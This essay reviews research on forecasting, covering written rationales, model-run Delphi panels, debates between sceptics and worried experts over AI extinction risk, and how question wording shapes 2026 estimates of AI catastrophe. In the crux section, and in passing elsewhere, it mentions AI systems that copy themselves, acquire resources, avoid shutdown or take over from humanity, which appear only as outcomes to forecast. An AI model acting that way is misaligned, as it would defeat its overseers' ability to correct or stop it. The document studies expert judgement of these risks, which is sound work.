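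These results are evidence against judging forecasters' accuracy by the quality of their rationales, since the process group wrote more persuasive rationales but made worse forecasts. An organisation that wants its staff to learn from one another might still accept less accurate forecasts in exchange for better rationales, or choose the hybrid system, which kept most of both benefits.

It's less clear what the experiment means for experts on rare catastrophes, since nobody can regularly score their accuracy. Chang and colleagues think the outcome group did better because its members could try different strategies and keep what worked. In line with this, individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. Without feedback, judging experts on outcomes might have no advantage over judging them on reasoning.

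For such experts, it matters more whether process accountability beats no accountability at all, and the experiment can't settle that. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, much worse than any of the others, but the researchers recruited that group differently, didn't assign people to it at random, and gave it no training. Hoffmann and colleagues made this comparison properly in laboratory experiments, though with imaginary insects, and found no benefit.

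People in every group could write rationales, so the experiment shows the effect of researchers judging people on their reasons but doesn't isolate the effect of writing those reasons down.

### Language models that read one another's reasons

Researchers can control what a language model knows before it makes a forecast, which is hard to do with people. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best models. Each model gave a probability and a rationale, read those of the other two, and then answered again.

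Each group contained either three different models or three copies of one model. Within a group, either every model received the same background information or each received a different part of it. The table gives the log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
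| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models with the same information improved by about 4%, meaning that the typical probability they gave to the actual outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. Even this result is fragile, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for them, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Copies of one model did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

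Dividing the information made little difference, even though it should have made reading the rationales more valuable. This was probably because the information was not very useful. Models that received all of it were not significantly more accurate than models that received none.

Because the models saw probabilities and reasons together, the experiment can't show which helped. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) separated the two in a simpler task in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. Three small models from different companies were given photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. Seeing one another's numbers made them more accurate, and discussing their estimates in short messages helped more. Discussion also produced more accurate forecasts than averaging did for 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. As in Schneider and Schramm's study,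 copies of one model did not benefit.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof by Choi, Zhu and Li that, under certain assumptions about how models form beliefs, debate among models with identical inputs is a martingale, meaning that a round of debate may change individual answers but does not change the models' expected accuracy. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) cites studies in which simple voting often beat several rounds of debate among similar models.

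Even when models have different information, they may fail to share it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which groups of models got 30.1% of answers right when the evidence was divided among them, while a single model with all the evidence got 80.7%. A rationale can pool knowledge only if its writer includes information the others lack.

The form of the reasoning can also affect accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt asked for a story, even with the same news articles. This is a reason to be cautious about vivid scenarios, which can also make people overestimate the probability of a chain of events.

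### Delphi panels made of models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced everyone in a Delphi study with language models. A model played five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who gave estimates and reasons. A mediator, also a model, summarised the answers without saying who gave them, and the experts then revised their answers.

The panels made good estimates where their accuracy could be checked. Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity test and asked a panel to estimate it from other agents' results. For the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. But the panelists answered only once, without seeing one another's reasons, so these tests don't show whether exchanging reasons helped.

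Lorenz and Fritz used the full exchange to repeat three studies of human experts, with models playing the experts. Two studies were on cybercrime and one was on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The model panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities, but less well on distant dates and open-ended counts. In one of the cybercrime studies, experts played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before they read the mediator's summary and 0.5 afterwards. When different models played the same expert, the gap only fell from 4.8 points to 4.4. Looking only at one model's final answers would therefore have made the panel's estimates seem much more certain than was justified.

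In the same study, the only simulated expert on one panel to read a question about ransomware correctly gave up its answer when the others disagreed. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about victims who paid. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth expert in the Claude panel answered $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was unusually high. The fifth expert in the GPT panel kept its answer and explained that the others were probably mixing up two quantities. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

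The Claude panel's written rationales would not have exposed the mistake. They used phrases like "modest increases", and the $165,000 appeared only in the models' private reasoning. The estate agents who didn't mention the listing price gave similarly incomplete explanations, but researchers had no private record of their thinking to check.

Rationales did not explain much of the disagreement between panels either. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and model rationales by 11 patterns of reasoning, such as naming a technical limit or expressing doubt. After they controlled for the panel and the question, these patterns explained only another 1.8% of the variation in estimates. When asked how many criminal groups would be active if they had a very capable AI system, both model panels named the same limits, such as law enforcement, but the GPT panel's median was 27 and the Claude panel's was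 175. Two experts on extinction could likewise list the same safeguards and still disagree greatly about how well they would work.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to people. Human experts may gain more from one another's reasons, because a virologist and a historian have less knowledge in common than copies of a model, which share nearly all of it. People also have reputations to protect and get tired of reading. It is easier to imagine the same failures in a human panel, since people also misread questions, leave out their real reasons and give way to a mistaken majority.

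### Forecasts below 5%

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, IARPA chose tournament questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, and most concerned events between a month and a year away. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analysed 123 events for which superforecasters had estimated probabilities in the tournament's second year, and 23 of them (19%) happened. That rate is almost 200 times the 0.1% probability an expert might give a catastrophe.

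Errors in small probabilities also hardly affect Brier scores. A method could therefore improve a tournament's average score by 10% while making every estimate of a rare event worse.

Karvetski and colleagues' analysis of the 2019 tournament has a further problem with small probabilities. To remove forecasts made when the answer was already obvious, they dropped any for which the consensus at the time had scored 0.0025 or better, which is the score for giving 95% to what actually happened. This cut the data from 75,479 forecasts to 44,748. When the consensus gave an event a 3% chance, for example, forecasts were dropped if the event didn't happen and kept if it did. Where the consensus was 5% or less, the remaining data would therefore include only events that happened, which favours anyone who gave high probabilities.

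There is some evidence that forecasters can tell small probabilities apart. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who studied tournament forecasts with Mellers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. That is a reason to write 1% or 4% rather than "very unlikely", which covers both on the IPCC's scale. But the finding concerns how forecasters state their estimates, not whether they explain them, and neither the accountability experiment nor Karvetski and colleagues' study gives separate results for forecasts below 5%.

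Forecasters can also look accurate on rare events without much insight. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of unlikely events that did not occur.

Researchers can test forecasts of slow, uncommon changes by waiting for the outcomes. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about whether national borders would change and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Researchers could not score all of these forecasts until 2022.

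## Does long argument between opponents bring extinction estimates together?

The two longest attempts to bring people's estimates of human extinction together through argument moved them only slightly closer, if at all. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI write down their reasons, read the other side's, and argue for weeks or months. Both times, the worried participants' final estimates were many times higher than those of the unworried participants. Unlike most research on rationales, these studies concerned an unprecedented catastrophe.

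### Four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts, though *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages. People forecast alone, then in teams from their own camp, and only later exchanged arguments with the other camp. The organisers wanted rationales from the start. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could win money for persuasive arguments, for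 forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for predicting other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring).

The table shows the groups' final estimates. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The AI rows give the medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
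|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views, although the organisers had expected discussion to bring them together. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not.

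Everyone in the XPT had to write rationales, so the tournament can't isolate the effect of writing them. Changes over time are also hard to interpret because 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who left were less worried than those who stayed, the experts' median would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

Participants may also have argued in less depth than the four months suggest. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had people try to persuade each other on 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, but who came to see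 the problem as possibly solvable after McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning. Other participants recalled that people were tired by the time the two camps met, and that comment threads were a poor place to find out what someone disagreed about.

### Eight weeks on a single question

The institute's follow-up addressed several of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what separates them and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a 2025 article in Risk Analysis, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

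In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI discussed whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

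The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants also argued on a private forum, and most of the sceptics questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

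The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Whether that counts as convergence depends on the measure.

| Gap between the groups | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | −20% |
| Medians, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | −8% |
| Means, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | −16% |
| Means, log-odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | −2% |

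The sceptics' median estimate rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so both groups became less worried on average.

Percentage points are particularly misleading here. The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% cut its odds by a quarter. If the sceptics had also cut their odds by a quarter, their median would have dropped from 0.1% to 0.075%. The gap in percentage points would still have shrunk by 20%, but the two groups would have been as far apart in log-odds as before.

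The reasons people gave for changing their estimates also suggest that argument had little effect. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had responded more strongly to AI since the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

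The project had no comparison group that followed the news without arguing, so even the 8% fall in log-odds can't be confidently attributed to the debate.

Small changes may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held, which people can do without agreeing on a probability.

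### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. A good crux has to have a real chance of going either way and has to matter if it does. For example, suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They think there is a 35% chance that AI systems will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030, and would raise their estimate to 28% if that happened. Their estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 15.7%, because

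0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

A crux question can bring two opponents together if they expect to disagree less once they know the answer. The participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The one expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

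| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it comes | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 22.8% | 0.1% |

For the median pair of opponents on this measure, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't expect their estimate to change much. If they think there is a probability c of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, their current estimate must be at least c × 1%, so c can be no more than 10%. The median sceptic put c at 1%. If METR did report such an AI, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise tenfold, but the crux is weak on average because the sceptics don't expect that finding.

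Resolving several cruxes might close more of the gap than resolving any one of them. Nobody knows how much more, because Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants what they would think if several were resolved at once. Twenty cruxes that each closed 5% of the gap would not close all of it, because the same developments in AI would probably settle many of them.

The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were more often about new lethal technologies or AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Some popular topics mattered to hardly anyone. For instance, learning whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year up to 2030 would not have changed either group's median estimate.

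### Did they misunderstand each other?

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives this some support, because those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the survey can't show that reading would change a sceptic's mind.

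The 2023 project is better evidence against the objection. At the end, participants wrote down what they thought were the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side's account of the other's case closely matched the original. The sceptics knew, for instance, that the concerned group feared competition would make AI companies careless.

The summaries did not match the other side's arguments perfectly. Some sceptics had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. That argument does not appear in the summary of what the concerned participants wrote on the sceptics' behalf, even though timing turned out to be one of the main disagreements between the groups. The sceptics left out the concerned side's point that survival would require many things to go right. Each person could list only three arguments, so an omission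 doesn't prove that anyone had misunderstood. It does show that people can summarise an opponent's case fairly and still leave out an important argument.

Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, considers the objection refuted. In Rodriguez and Harris's 2024 interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said there was no evidence that participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100. That is true, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours. A bigger limitation is that the institute chose its sceptics from people who had stayed below 1% through four months of the XPT, so they were bound to be hard to persuade. An undecided expert might have responded quite differently to the same eight weeks.

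### Why Bayesian theory predicts agreement

If the participants understood each other, their failure to agree seems to conflict with a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises. Suppose two people started with the same probabilities before seeing any evidence and updated them perfectly by Bayes' rule. If their current estimates and the fact that both are rational are common knowledge, the estimates must be the same. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. An opponent's estimate is evidence about what the opponent has seen, so a rational person who hears a much higher number should wonder what they have missed.

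The assumption that most clearly fails is the one about identical priors. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is just addition:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of the evidence.

If two people pool all their evidence and agree on its weight, they add the same number to their starting log-odds, so the gap between them on that scale doesn't change. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% learn something that they agree multiplies the odds by ten. They move to 1% and 77%. If the news instead divides the odds by ten, they move to 0.01% and 3.2%. Both update correctly in each case, but the gap in percentage points triples in the first and shrinks from about 25 to about 3 in the second.

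The differences Rosenberg and colleagues found between the two groups look like different priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a century unlikely. The concerned group started from past cases where a more intelligent species arrived, such as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Neither starting point is obviously unreasonable, and no experiment can settle which comparison fits AI.

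Different priors about speed would also explain why the groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%.

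That agreement is partly due to the wider question, which counts disasters that people could survive. If a 30% risk over a thousand years were spread evenly, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. So the sceptics must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to fall short of a permanent collapse. They also thought AI was much more likely to kill a majority of people than nearly everyone. Their median was 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, compared with 32% in the concerned group.

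Aumann's other assumptions may fail too. In the XPT, strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so estimates were not common knowledge. Some participants in the 2023 project also doubted their opponents' reasoning. One sceptic complained that the concerned side spent too much time in like-minded groups, imagining disasters based on theories.

### How much an argument should count

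Even people with the same prior can disagree about how much weight to give the evidence. The concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help with forecasting.

Suppose two experts both start at 0.1% and read the same careful argument that AI will destroy humanity. The first thinks clever people would produce an argument this good 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The odds should rise by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 0.15%. The second agrees with the 90% figure but thinks such a good argument would appear only 10% of the time if there were no danger, so the odds rise by a factor of nine, to about 0.9%. Both understood every step, so to narrow the gap they would need to discuss how often arguments of this kind had turned out to be right, rather than spend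 another month explaining the steps.

This may be why the METR question mattered to the sceptics. They typically said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their minds, though theories about them had not.

The two sides also disagreed, as Carlsmith and Soares did, about whether extinction or survival would require a long chain of events. Sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while at least one concerned participant thought survival would require many things to go right.

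### Loyalty to peers

Participants expected to be influenced by the people they already trusted. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk, and for the median concerned participant it was whether respected alignment researchers would.

| If this group changes its mind by 2030 | Concerned estimate | Sceptical estimate |
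|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 6% (otherwise 32%) | 0.1% (otherwise 0.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 28% (otherwise 17%) | 1% (otherwise 0.02%) |

The median sceptic would ignore it if alignment researchers changed their minds, while the concerned group would give some weight to a change among superforecasters. The sceptics might reasonably say that superforecasters have a record of accuracy and alignment researchers, as a group, do not. The concerned group could answer that superforecasters built that record on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so.

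This could be normative influence, as in some Delphi panels, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks informational influence is more likely. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds about AI, something surprising has probably happened. When people can't see what their peers think, those who follow evidence should still respond to it, while those who follow their peers should wait until they can. The project did not test this.

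Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for the XPT results. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Karger and colleagues also report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if these people sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after several more years of progress.

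### Who should have moved?

The 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 show which group was more accurate about some of the developments that were supposed to lead to extinction, though not which was right about extinction itself. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual results of four tests.

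| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly that result favours the experts' view of AI progress. The four results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, while treating the results as a single piece of evidence gives only about 3 to 1. Either way, the superforecasters should have moved towards the experts on how fast AI would improve.

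In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster raised the probability of AI-caused extinction from 0.38% to 1% when assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. So a typical superforecaster who fully accepted that assumption would still have been at a third of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores are little evidence about either.

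The worried side can reasonably reply that if assuming the world changes slowly made the superforecasters miss the progress in AI, and also lowers their extinction estimates, they should trust those estimates less. But the assumption did well elsewhere. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate.

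So the superforecasters had good reason to raise their estimates somewhat, but the results give the experts no comparable reason to lower theirs. The results therefore don't justify a compromise between the two groups' estimates, which a researcher who treats convergence as success would have hoped for.

### Newcomers move more

An audience that knew less about the arguments changed its mind much faster. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the critic of Carlsmith's report, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

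Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Thirty-five people changed their answers, 29 of them upwards.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
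|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' figure comes from two people, so it is no evidence that experts become less worried. But the trend across the whole audience was clear, and the groups had started with similar estimates.

Under Bayes' rule, an argument should change someone's estimate only the first time they hear it. People who had read a great deal about AI risk had already taken most of Soares's points into account, and by the end of the XPT the same was presumably true of the superforecasters. On this view, the long debates moved estimates little because the participants soon ran out of new things to tell each other and spent the extra hours repeating arguments whose weight they disagreed about.

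Persuasion by a confident speaker would produce much the same result, though. The audience had chosen to attend, heard one invited speaker, and answered again after the event, when some may have felt they ought to sound more worried. There was no control group, and Kestin and Soares were studying their own event. Confidence also rose, most among people who had known little beforehand. It rose among Boje and Murnighan's students too, including those who worked alone and had learned nothing new.

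Like Bolger and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, the survey could also have missed large changes in small estimates, because its lowest range was "under 5%".

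## How do current estimates of AI catastrophe depend on the way experts are asked?

Estimates published in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 anywhere from 0.3% to more than 20%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a catastrophe, and some may come from the format in which they asked for answers. All the researchers collected written reasons, but the published estimates include no comparison group that answered without giving reasons. Any effect of writing reasons would have to be large to be noticeable next to the effect of the question.

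### Three recent estimates

The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries took part in a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks. In one set of estimates, which assumed that organisations and governments would take no extra measures against those risks, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

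The lowest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the ninth wave, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, using a system it calls the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median forecasts as 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook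 (AIRO)* (2026).

| | Delphi | LEAP | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 272 AI risk specialists | AI experts | Four AI models |
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm of another kind | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | At least 10% of humanity dies |
| Reasons | Optional, and shown to other experts between rounds | Written rationales collected | Short rationale with each model's forecasts |
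| Figure reported | Mean | Median | Median |
| Estimate by 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | 0.3% | 0.47% |

### A million deaths or a tenth of humanity

LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold. Saeri and colleagues note this difference when they compare their results with forecasting tournaments, which produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

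LEAP is a good test of how much the threshold matters, because the institute also asked the panel about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. The odds differed by a factor of 80 even though the panel, survey and deadline were the same.

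The smaller event also allows a rough comparison with the Delphi estimates. Experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. That implies a probability of about

0.25 × 62% = 15.5%

by 2031. The five most severe risks in the Delphi study had estimates between 12.8% and 21.5% for the five years to September 2030. The match is partly luck, since 50 deaths is a far lower bar than a million and multiplying two medians is only an approximation. But it does show that LEAP's experts may be much closer to the Delphi panel than their 0.3% suggests.

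Both definitions also let an event qualify through either deaths or money, so the probability depends largely on whichever threshold is easier to reach. The Delphi definition requires a million deaths or $100 billion, a ratio of $100,000 per death. LEAP's smaller event requires 50 deaths or the same sum, which is $2 billion per death. AIRO's category for lesser incidents starts at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million per death. An AI error that crashed one airliner could meet LEAP's definition but fall far short of the other two. A wave of online fraud could meet the Delphi definition without killing anyone.

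*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* falls between these extremes. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over five years, these become about 1.5% and 7.3%. LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 covers a different disaster and a different length of time, so its match with the annual 0.3% here doesn't mean the two groups agreed.

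The threshold can change which group gives the higher estimate. In the XPT, superforecasters gave extinction from AI about an eighth of the probability that AI experts did. For LEAP's smaller event, superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. This fits the superforecasters' habit of starting from how often things have happened before, because accidents that kill 50 people are common and human extinction has no precedent.

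### What the written reasons revealed

The Delphi experts' comments show that some of them were answering different questions. Several wrote that fraud or cyberattacks already exceed the catastrophic level of "$20b per year". The official threshold was $100 billion, so these experts had evidently divided it across the five years and added up losses from many separate crimes. Other experts may have been thinking of a single disaster.

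Suppose two experts both expect AI-enabled fraud to cost $25 billion a year. One adds up the losses over five years, gets $125 billion, and puts the probability of catastrophe near 100%. The other counts only a single $100 billion event and might say 1%. Their average is about 50%, even though they agree about what will happen.

One participant called the question about inequality and unemployment "severely flawed" because it could count job losses as a catastrophe even if society as a whole became richer. For example, a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose enough to qualify, $100 billion, if they were out of work for a year. Another participant asked whether to count all the harm done with AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants.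 If doctors would otherwise rely on an expensive test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover, it isn't obvious how many deaths to blame on the formula.

The scale also had no category for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" stopped, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" started, and one expert asked where to put them. Saeri and colleagues had first set the start of the top category at $10 billion, but raised it after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than that every year.

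It is also ambiguous what counts as a disaster caused by AI. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the Delphi results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. LEAP's experts answered both versions of their own question, and gave a catastrophe from any cause a 4.2% chance by 2050, about twice their figure for AI. In their rationales, those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed less of the risk to AI thought the other dangers could cause a catastrophe on their own. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same pandemic but disagree about whether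 to count it as caused by AI.

### Did the Delphi experts change their minds?

Before later rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed the experts histograms of the group's answers, anonymized comments from others, and AI-written summaries of those comments. The experts could then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The main results compare risks and scenarios, not rounds, so they don't show how far the estimates moved. Some of the published comments describe revisions. One expert now considered the companies that deploy AI "primarily responsible" for polluting the information people rely on, because other participants had pointed out that the pollution happens when someone uses a system. Another raised several vulnerability ratings after thinking about lawsuits and fines. Others wrote that they stood by their answers. But most of these revisions concern who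 is vulnerable or responsible, and Saeri and colleagues chose the comments to illustrate lines of reasoning, so we can't infer from them how many people revised a probability.

The survey form also made it easy not to revise. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, so an expert who skimmed the feedback and left those answers unchanged would look the same in the data as one who read every comment and remained unconvinced. Anyone who compares the rounds in the public data will need to allow for this. They will also need to allow for the fact that experts saw the group's numbers and reasons together, and that no separate group answered again without seeing either.

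### How the answer format can raise a number

Instead of asking for a single probability, Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The lean towards an equal split that Fox and Clemen found would pull the answer for catastrophe towards 20%. If an expert's own belief is 0.3% and the equal split has a weight of 10%, the answer comes to

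0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.3%.

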